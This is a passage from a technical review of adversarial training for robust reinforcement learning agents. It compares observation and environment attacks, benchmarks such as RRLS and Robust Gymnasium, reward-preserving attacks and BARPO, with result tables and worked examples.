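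The agents for Cart-pole and Mountain Car, where a weak car has to reach the top of a hill, learned with double deep Q-learning (DDQN), which has a Q network but no separate actor. The hopper and HalfCheetah agents learned with DDPG. After ordinary training, each agent trained under attack for as many steps again, from 40,000 in Mountain Car to 2 million for HalfCheetah. The ordinary agents used for comparison trained for the same total number of steps.

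Each agent trained with the default physical parameters. Pattanaik and colleagues then tested it over a grid of other values, with 100 episodes at each point and four training runs. In Cart-pole, they varied the mass of the cart and the length of the pole, and the attack-trained agents scored higher across a wide range. In Mountain Car, the gains were largest where the engine was barely strong enough to reach the top, because no policy could succeed with a weaker engine and ordinary agents succeeded easily with a stronger one. The attack-trained hopper and HalfCheetah agents also did better. The paper presents the results as colour maps without error estimates, so the size of these gains is uncertain.

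One likely reason for the difference from OACN is that this attack checks whether a false observation does any harm. It works in three steps:

1. It computes a gradient that points towards more harmful observations.
2. It tries several random distances along this direction, and for each one finds the action that the agent would choose.
3. It looks up the Q of that action in the true state, and keeps the observation whose action has the lowest Q.

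For DDPG, part of the gradient in the first step measures the effect of actually changing the state, which is the same flaw as in OACN's gradient. The third step corrects for this by rejecting any false observation that looks alarming but leaves the agent's action as good as before. With this check, the attack resembles OAAN because the agent makes real mistakes and has to recover from them. OAAN also helped a little in HighwayEnv.

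The check also made the attacks stronger. In Cart-pole and Mountain Car, random noise with the check did more damage than the same number of gradient steps without it.

A second reason may be that the agents learn from different observations. PPO adjusts the probability of an action given the observation the agent saw, which under OACN is false. DDQN and DDPG can learn from actions chosen in any way, including by mistake. In the published pseudocode, the agent chooses its action from the false observation, but the reward depends on that action and the true state. If the program stores the true state, the agent learns that braking at a real gap of 30 m was a bad idea, but never learns to link a false reading of 20 m with safety. The false observation then only makes the agent try harmful actions, much as an attack on its actions would.

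The tests also differ. A pole that is longer than expected makes the agent's usual actions slightly wrong, and an agent that has practised recovering from wrong actions is well prepared for that. In dense traffic, an agent needs to judge distances accurately, which is the ability that OACN damages.

Neither paper distinguishes between these explanations. A developer could do so by adding the check to OACN in HighwayEnv and, in a separate experiment, training a DDQN agent there while storing the true states. If the second change alone removed the harm, the cause would be the stored observations rather than the attack.

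Pattanaik and colleagues also found higher returns at the default parameters, and EACN agents beat the Baseline in light traffic. Part of the improvement in both studies may therefore come from better learning in general. Attacks take the agent to states it would otherwise rarely see, which can help an agent that has not finished learning its task, even in the training environment.

### Training agents that fail completely under attack

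An attack that stops the agent from ever succeeding also stops it from learning, as happened with online rFVI. Wang and Liu faced this problem in the cooking game Overcooked, where their attack adds onions and dishes to the kitchen before the game starts. The attack chooses them using the actor's gradient, without a critic. It excludes placements that occurred often in the recorded games, since the agent has already learned those.

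Three objects were enough to reduce some agents' scores almost to zero, so Wang and Liu developed Boosted Adversarial Training (BAT), which has two stages.

The first stage uses supervised learning. The program records 20 ordinary games and adds the attack's objects to the recorded observations, without playing the games again. It then trains a copy of the agent to act in the altered kitchens roughly as the original agent acted in the unaltered ones. For a recorded state s and its altered version ŝ, the loss is

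KL( π_T(· | s) ‖ π_new(· | ŝ) ) + max( |V(s) − V_new(ŝ)| − 0.05 |V(s)|, 0 )

The first term measures how far the new policy is from π_T, a softened version of the old one. The program softens the old policy by dividing the actor's logits by a temperature T, here 1.5, before converting them to probabilities. With two actions, this turns probabilities of 90% and 10% into about 81% and 19%. The new agent starts from the old behaviour but can still react to the objects. The second term also gives the critic some freedom to change. If the old value was 100, the new critic can output anything between 95 and 105 without a penalty. A further loss keeps both networks close to their old outputs in the unaltered kitchens.

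In the second stage, the agent trains with PPO for 8 million steps, compared with 10 million in its original training. Games start from the normal kitchen, from five kitchens chosen by the attack, or from five with random objects.

Wang and Liu tested BAT on agents trained by self-play, in which one policy controls both cooks, and on agents trained with a varied group of partners. They compared BAT with three alternatives: extra training without any defence; RADIAL, a method designed to resist small changes to observations; and training on the same set of starting kitchens without the supervised stage. The table shows the published scores averaged over six kitchen layouts.

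| Training | Normal kitchen | Random objects | Objects chosen by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra self-play | 374 | 46 | 18 |
| Extra training, varied partners | 393 | 76 | 32 |
| RADIAL | 248 | 64 | 44 |
| Varied starting kitchens | 368 | 193 | 129 |
| BAT after self-play | 418 | 249 | 164 |
| BAT after varied partners | 454 | 293 | 194 |

BAT helps, but varied starting kitchens account for much of the gain. Under attack, BAT after self-play did much better than varied starts in two of the six layouts, about equally well in two, and somewhat worse in two, so the supervised stage is most valuable in particular kitchens. Agents trained with BAT after self-play still lost about 60% of their normal score under attack, and the attack's chosen objects did more damage than random ones in every layout.

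The supervised stage relies on the agent's old actions still working after the attack, which Wang and Liu assume explicitly. In the kitchen they usually do, because an onion on a spare counter confuses the agent but rarely gets in its way. The stage teaches the agent to treat an unfamiliar observation like a familiar one, which is correct in the kitchen but harmed OACN agents in traffic. It would also be dangerous against EACN, because an agent that repeated its old actions after the car ahead had moved 20 m closer might drive into it.

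The study complements the EACN experiments by testing trained agents under attack, but only in the kitchens where they trained and only against random placements and its own attack. Wang and Liu cite EACN but do not compare BAT with it.

### Benchmarks for changed dynamics

EACN's inventors produced its results themselves and chose the environments and the kind of change. In *Robust Gymnasium*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) criticize this practice across the field, noting that researchers often evaluate robust agents in one-off environments that can be narrow or too closely fitted to the proposed method. Public benchmarks with fixed tasks and changes are meant to solve this problem.

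*RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) is such a benchmark, built from six MuJoCo robots. It provides ranges for one to three physical parameters per robot, mostly taken from the M2TD3 experiments. For the hopper, for example, friction, torso mass and thigh mass can all vary. Agents are scored on a grid of constant parameter values, as in the M2TD3 tests, so the scores measure how an agent copes with an unfamiliar body or floor, not how it reacts to sudden disturbances.

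Zouitine and colleagues compared five methods on five of the robots with three varying parameters each. All the methods used TD3, which removed the disadvantage that RARL had in the M2TD3 experiments. They trained ten agents per method for 5 million steps. The scores below are averaged over the robots and scaled so that ordinary TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1.

| Method | Worst case | Average case |
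|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TD3 | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomization | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| NR-MDP, whose adversary disturbs the agent's actions | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| M2TD3 | 1 | 1 |

M2TD3 had the best worst-case score on four of the five robots. Domain randomization scored slightly higher on HalfCheetah, but the difference was not significant. RARL improved worst-case performance but reduced average performance.

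The results behind the averages are very noisy. On the task where a humanoid has to stand up, the scores of ordinary TD3 agents varied by more than twice the difference between TD3 and M2TD3, so this task provides almost no evidence about which method is better. The same task also accounts for most of NR-MDP's poor worst-case result. Without it, NR-MDP's average would be about −0.18.

This comparison does not include EACN. Neither does *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024), which uses a similar grid to test its own method, IWOCS, against M2TD3, RARL and domain randomization. IWOCS looks for the worst parameters with an evolutionary search, which needs no gradient. It struggled on the four-legged Ant, possibly because the parameter range includes near-zero mass and friction. At those values the robot moves chaotically, and its returns become too noisy to guide the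 search. A critic would also have to learn from these noisy returns.

Testing EACN in RRLS would take extra work because the benchmark lets an adversary set physical parameters or push on parts of the robot, whereas EACN changes positions and speeds directly. A developer would have to write M for each robot and make sure it never puts a leg through the floor. The work would be worthwhile because the test would use changes in mass and friction, which differ much more from EACN's perturbations than dense traffic does.

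Robust Gymnasium covers a wider range of changes. It has more than sixty tasks, including some with robot arms, a robot hand or teams of agents. Separate modules can disturb the agent's observations and rewards, its actions, or the environment. A disturbance can be random noise, a lasting change such as a torso that grows from 0.3 to 0.5, an outside event such as wind, or a change chosen by an adversary. It can occur at every step, once per episode or at other intervals.

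Any algorithm can serve as the adversary. Gu and colleagues include a large language model that receives a description of the task, the current state and the reward, and outputs a false state for the agent. In their experiments, existing methods often performed poorly on the harder tasks even when only one module was active. The shared interface would let researchers compare EACN directly with learned adversaries on the same robot, although not every task supports every kind of disturbance.

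## Setting the strength of the attack

EACN perturbs every state by the same length ε, and its results depended heavily on ε. In some tasks, no single value works well. In their 2026 paper, Schott and colleagues illustrate this with a narrow bridge. Suppose the bridge is 2 m wide, the agent walks along the middle, and the attack pushes it sideways before every step. A push of 1.2 m slows the agent slightly on open ground but sends it over the edge of the bridge. If the developer reduces ε to 0.2 m, the agent can cross, but the pushes on open ground become too weak for it to learn much from them.

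An agent that falls off the bridge every time cannot learn which of its actions were better. Online rFVI failed in the same way. If a slightly longer route avoids the bridge, strong attacks near the bridge are useful because they teach the agent to take that route. If the bridge is the only way across, attacks on it must be weak enough to leave the agent a chance to recover.

### Rewarding the adversary for small disturbances

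If a learned adversary's reward is exactly the negative of the agent's, its best choice is almost always the largest disturbance. Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019) looked for a remedy in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to change lanes in a simulated car against such adversaries. Some agents became too cautious, some failed early in training and never recovered, and others adapted so closely to constant full-strength disturbances that they coped badly with different ones.

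The semi-cooperative reward gives the adversary a bonus for keeping its disturbances below the limit. While the agent is weak, small disturbances do about as much damage as large ones, so the adversary uses small ones to earn the bonus. Once the agent can handle those, the adversary has to give up the bonus to do damage, so the attack gets stronger as the agent improves.

In the lane-changing task, the adversary could alter acceleration and steering by up to 20% of their maximum. The bonus worked best with fictitious self-play (FSP). The resulting agent had no collisions, even against an adversary trained specifically to attack it. It was also safer than an ordinary agent when Ma and colleagues limited how fast the car could steer or changed the distance between its axles, though it earned slightly less reward. Most of the other adversarially trained agents were worse than the ordinary one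 in both reward and safety.

In the EACN experiments, Schott and colleagues gave the bonus a weight of w = 0.2, which raised the distance FSP agents drove in dense traffic from 1,600 to 2,000 m. They tried weights from 0 to 0.5 and, as with ε, chose the one that gave the best result in dense traffic.

In *ARC* (2021), another driving study, the adversary drives the car in front. Purely competitive training again made agents overcautious or made them forget how to drive normally, so *ARC* adds an extra loss that preserves the agent's ordinary driving. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) rewards the adversary for causing dangerous events instead of for lowering the agent's reward, and adds constraints to the agent's training to keep the agent from overfitting to the attack.

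A bonus for small disturbances limits their size but not the damage they do. If a gentle push is enough to knock the agent off the bridge, the adversary can cause the fall and still earn the bonus.

### Limiting how fast the environment changes

Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, limited the speed of the attack. Their adversary controls physical parameters ω, such as mass and friction, and can change them by at most L per step:

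‖ω_next − ω‖ ≤ L

Limiting how much the adversary can change the environment's parameters at each step gives an attack between one that fixes them for a whole episode and one that chooses new ones at every step. Zouitine and colleagues scaled each parameter to run from 0 to 1 and set the limit, L, to 0.001, so the adversary needs 1,000 steps to move one parameter across its whole range.

The adversary's next options depend on the current parameters, ω, so the value of a state does too. If the agent can observe ω, repeated Bellman updates converge to a unique solution, but if it cannot, there may be no best fixed policy. Zouitine and colleagues also trained agents that could not observe ω, because that case is more realistic.

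They added the speed limit to RARL and M2TD3 and trained ten agents per method on each of five MuJoCo robots. To find the most damaging slow attack, they trained a new adversary against each trained agent for 5 million steps. The scores below are for agents that could not observe ω. They are scaled as in the RRLS benchmark, so ordinary TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1.

| Method | Worst slow attack | Worst constant parameters | Average over constant parameters |
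|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 1.47 | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| RARL | −0.08 | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| RARL with the speed limit | 1.46 | 0.92 | 1.53 |
| M2TD3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| M2TD3 with the speed limit | 2.90 | 1.02 | 2.91 |

With the speed limit, M2TD3's average-case score almost tripled, and its worst-case score stayed the same. This is probably because a slow adversary takes much of each episode to reach the worst parameters, so the agent also trains under milder ones. The worst-case scores are uncertain and differ between robots. On the four-legged Ant, M2TD3 with the speed limit scored −0.06 under the worst constant parameters, no better than ordinary TD3.

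A slow attack can still be severe. *TCRL* (2026) describes attackers that learn an agent's reward function from its past rewards and use that function to choose perturbations that intensify over time. Friction that falls slowly may also reach its lowest value just as the agent steps onto the bridge.

### Preserving a share of the return

Schott and colleagues' 2026 method, reward-preserving attacks, limits the damage directly. Let Q_nom(s, a) be the return of the best policy when there is no attack, and Q_worst(s, a) the return of the best policy under the most harmful attack within the budget ε. An attack preserves a share α if the best policy against that attack can still achieve

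Q_attack(s, a) ≥ Q_worst(s, a) + α( Q_nom(s, a) − Q_worst(s, a) )

For example, suppose the nominal value is 100, the worst-case value is 20 and α = 0.6. A value of at least 20 + 0.6 × (100 − 20) = 68 must then remain achievable. If perturbations of size 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 leave achievable values of 90, 75 and 50, the largest permitted size is 0.1. At the start of the bridge, with the same nominal and worst-case values, the three sizes might leave 80, 40 and 20, so the limit there would be 0.05.

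Setting α = 0 allows any attack within the budget. With α = 1, the attack must leave the full nominal return achievable. Q_attack is the value of the best policy against the attack, so the task stays solvable even if the current agent fails completely, as long as a better one could succeed.

Mixing the nominal and worst environments at each step does not preserve the return in proportion to the nominal environment's weight. Suppose crossing the bridge takes ten steps, and the agent never falls in the nominal environment but falls at the first step in the worst one. If each step follows the nominal environment with a probability of 60%, the agent gets across only 0.6% of the time, because 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006. To preserve 60% of the return, the agent must survive each step with a probability of about 95%.

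### When the agent prefers a safer route

The preserved share also determines how much nominal return the agent should give up for safety. Suppose the attack does as much damage as the rule permits. The value of each choice is then

(1 − α) Q_worst + α Q_nom

In this example, crossing the bridge has a nominal value of 100 and a worst-case value of 20. A detour has a nominal value of 90 and a worst-case value of 50. With α = 0.6, the bridge is worth 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 100 = 68 and the detour is worth 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 90 = 74, so the agent should take the detour. With α = 0.8, the bridge is worth 84 and the detour 82, so it should cross the bridge.

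Comparing the two expressions in general gives the condition for taking the safer route:

Q_worst(safe) − Q_worst(risky) > α/(1 − α) · ( Q_nom(risky) − Q_nom(safe) )

The left side is the gain in the worst case, which is 30 in the example. The bracket on the right is the nominal loss, which is 10. The loss is multiplied by 1.5 when α = 0.6 and by 4 when α = 0.8. The two routes are equally good at α = 0.75.

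The exact condition has a correction term, because an attack may leave more return than the rule requires, and this excess may differ between the two routes. Schott and colleagues show that the correction is at most proportional to ε. But for small ε, the attack's effect on the worst-case values is also at most proportional to ε, so this bound alone does not show that the correction is negligible. Schott and colleagues argue that the worst-case values change especially fast in dangerous places and can therefore outweigh the correction. This is plausible for a bridge, but they do not prove it in general.

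The budget ε still matters. If it is so large that the worst attack reduces both routes to 0, the bridge is worth 60 and the detour 54, and the agent crosses the bridge for any α above 0. Schott and colleagues prove more generally that if the worst attack destroys all reward everywhere, a reward-preserving attack leaves the order of the agent's choices unchanged. The agent can then learn to recover from pushes, but it has no reason to avoid the places where they are dangerous. To teach it to avoid those places, the developer needs an ε for which the safer route is better in the worst case.

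Schott and colleagues show the difference in a small grid world with an environment attack that changes the transition probabilities. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and has to reach a goal in the top-left corner without entering cells that end the episode with a reward of −1. An agent trained for the worst case became so cautious that it avoided the path to the goal. With α = 0.3, the agent reached the goal and still took the attack into account.

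To compute this solution, a program first calculates Q_nom and Q_worst for every state and action to get the required values. It starts with the full budget everywhere and slowly adjusts the limit for each state and action until the attack preserves enough value. It updates the values much faster than the limits, so the values stay accurate for the current limits. The procedure settles on a solution that satisfies the rule locally, which may not be the best overall. It also needs the exact transition probabilities, which a developer using deep reinforcement learning rarely has.

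### Estimating the limit with a critic

For larger problems, Schott and colleagues introduce a way to choose the size of the perturbation separately from its direction, which any existing attack can supply. With EACN, the direction would be the unit vector −∇V/‖∇V‖.

They train a critic Q_α(s, a, ‖δ‖), which takes the size of the perturbation as an extra input. It estimates the return if the current perturbation has this size and later ones follow the rule for α. A second critic, Q_c(s, a, ‖δ‖), estimates the return if every perturbation from now on has the same size. Its outputs at sizes 0 and ε stand in for the nominal and worst-case values, so the required value is

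(1 − α) Q_c(s, a, ε) + α Q_c(s, a, 0)

For an environment attack, one step of training then works like this:

1. The agent chooses action a in state s.
2. The program evaluates Q_α for 40 sizes, starting at ε and multiplying by 0.75 each time.
3. It takes the largest size for which Q_α is at least the required value. This is the limit for this state and action.
4. It draws the actual size at random, usually below the limit, and multiplies it by the direction to get δ.
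5. It applies δ and stores the transition together with the size.

For an observation attack, the program has to choose the size before the agent acts, so the critics do not take the action as input.

The program trains both critics on the stored transitions. The target for Q_c uses the same perturbation size in the next state as in the current state, much as M2TD3's critic keeps the same ω. The target for Q_α averages over the sizes that the program might draw in the next state. Q_c can learn from perturbations of every size, even though the rule uses only its values at 0 and ε. Training it only on transitions of those two sizes would discard most of the data.

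#### The reference policy

The definition refers to the best policy against each attack, which nobody knows during training. Schott and colleagues replace it with a reference policy, a copy of the agent that lags behind it. After each training cycle, the program moves the copy's weights 10% of the way towards the agent's current weights. The critics estimate the return of this copy, which changes slowly enough for their estimates to stay current. Because the agent collects the data, the program weights each transition by the reference policy's probability of the chosen action, divided by the agent's.

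The critics have to keep learning because the agent reaches new states as it improves, and an outdated critic may be badly wrong in those states. The attack could then shrink to nothing or jump to full strength, and Schott and colleagues warn that the agent may forget what it has learned.

The reference policy also weakens the guarantee. If the policy fails with or without an attack, its nominal and worst-case values are the same, so every attack size satisfies the rule. The attack would then run at full strength against an agent that can't do the task. This is a good reason to begin with a trained agent, as Schott and colleagues did.

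#### Drawing the size at random

The program draws attack sizes from an exponential distribution in which 1% of sizes exceed the limit. If it always used the largest permitted size, the critics would train on few other sizes and could not compare them. With a limit of 0.1, the average size is only about 0.022. Most attacks are much weaker than α permits, so α = 0.6 does not mean that the agent loses 40% of the gap. Schott and colleagues note that a developer can lower α to compensate.

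A second value, higher than ε, caps the sizes. In the experiments, ε was 0.3 and the cap was 0.5. The agent occasionally faced a very strong attack, while the required values still came from the smaller budget.

The largest permitted perturbation may be harmless in some states. For example, a car that the attack moves too far back no longer blocks the agent's lane change. If larger perturbations don't always do more damage, a developer could choose the permitted size with the lowest Q_α instead of the largest one.

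### Tests on HalfCheetah

Schott and colleagues tested the method on the running robot HalfCheetah. They trained a SAC agent for 20 million steps without attacks, then for 30 million more with attacks, using three random seeds per setting. The main attack changed only the agent's observations, in the direction that lowers Q(s, π(x + δ)).

They first checked the size selection on an agent that was no longer learning. Lower values of α led to larger perturbations and lower returns, as intended. As α approached 1, the return approached its nominal level.

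They then trained agents with different values of α and tested them without an attack and with perturbations of up to 0.2. Values of α between 0.3 and 0.7 worked well over the whole range, and α = 0.6 was best. Agents trained with one fixed perturbation size did well when the test used a similar size, but much less well when it was clearly smaller or larger. Agents trained with sizes drawn uniformly between 0 and ε coped with a wider range, but their returns were still lower than those of the agent trained with α = 0.6, which also performed better when there was no attack.

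The pattern was similar for two other observation attacks, one that changed the observation in a random direction and one that changed it to push the agent's action in a random direction. The same settings, α = 0.6 with a budget of 0.3 and a cap of 0.5, worked well for all three attacks. In some tests, an agent trained for the attack size being tested did slightly better, but it did worse under stronger attacks or no attack.

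These results support varying the size of the attack, but the evidence is weak. With three seeds, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations either side of the mean. Schott and colleagues also tuned α, ε and the cap for their own method, but only ε for uniform sizes. More importantly, the comparison does not isolate the effect of adapting to the state. The reward-preserving attack draws mostly small perturbations and a few large ones, while the uniform attack draws all sizes equally often. Training an agent with the same exponential distribution but a constant limit would show whether the adaptation helps or whether the mixture of sizes is enough.

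The HalfCheetah agents have been tested only against simple attacks that need no training, so a learned adversary might do far more damage. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests agents against a large population of learned attackers from three families, each with different training settings.

All the deep reinforcement learning experiments used observation attacks. Schott and colleagues describe an algorithm for environment attacks but left the experiments for future work, and no such experiments appear to have come out by October 2026. The results may not carry over to environment attacks, because changes to the environment persist and the critic would have to predict how they build up.

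### Robust agents with low returns

Training against strong attacks often lowers an agent's nominal return. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) examines whether this loss can be avoided under observation attacks. Earlier theory suggests that it can. If the attacker can show the agent only false observations that leave the best action unchanged, a policy exists that is best both with and without the attack.

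Policy gradient training usually does not find this policy. Li and colleagues prove, under smoothness assumptions, that training against the strongest attack approaches a point where small changes no longer improve the policy. That point may be far from the best policy, a limitation ordinary training shares. In practice, ordinary training tends to find policies with high returns that fail under attack, while training against the strongest attack tends to find robust policies with low returns.

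They explain the difference by picturing all possible policies as a landscape whose height is the return. The strongest attack barely lowers the landscape where policies are robust, but cuts deep valleys where they are fragile. An agent that improves in small steps cannot cross a valley to reach a higher peak. In an example with two states and two actions, about a third of the starting policies got stuck at a poor solution in this way.

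Their remedy, BARPO, keeps the same budget ε but weakens the attack. The attacker chooses the false observation that changes the agent's action probabilities most, measured by KL divergence, rather than the one that lowers the return most. BARPO also adds some ordinary training. Li and colleagues trained 17 agents per method with PPO and reported the median. Each cell gives the return without an attack, followed by the lowest average return under six attacks.

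| Robot | Ordinary PPO | Training against the strongest attack | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Training against the strongest attack reduced the nominal return by 32% to 72%. BARPO avoided most or all of this loss and also did better under attack. The weaker attack accounts for much of the improvement. Without the added ordinary training, BARPO's nominal returns were still 75% to 156% higher than those from training against the strongest attack. Its worst-case returns were 61% to 209% higher on three of the robots, but only 4% higher on the hopper.

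These experiments show that the most damaging attack can be a poor one to train against, even at a sensible ε. They are weaker evidence that the valleys are the cause. The valleys are easy to verify in the two-state example, but nobody can map the landscape of a large network, and a strong adversary might also harm training in other ways, such as by making the returns noisier.

The theory behind BARPO does not extend to environment attacks in general, because it assumes that the attack leaves the best action unchanged. An attack that pushes an agent on a bridge can make the detour the best action. In the earlier example, an agent that takes the detour loses 10 points of nominal return and gains 30 in the worst case, and no improvement in training would give it both the higher nominal return and the higher worst-case return.
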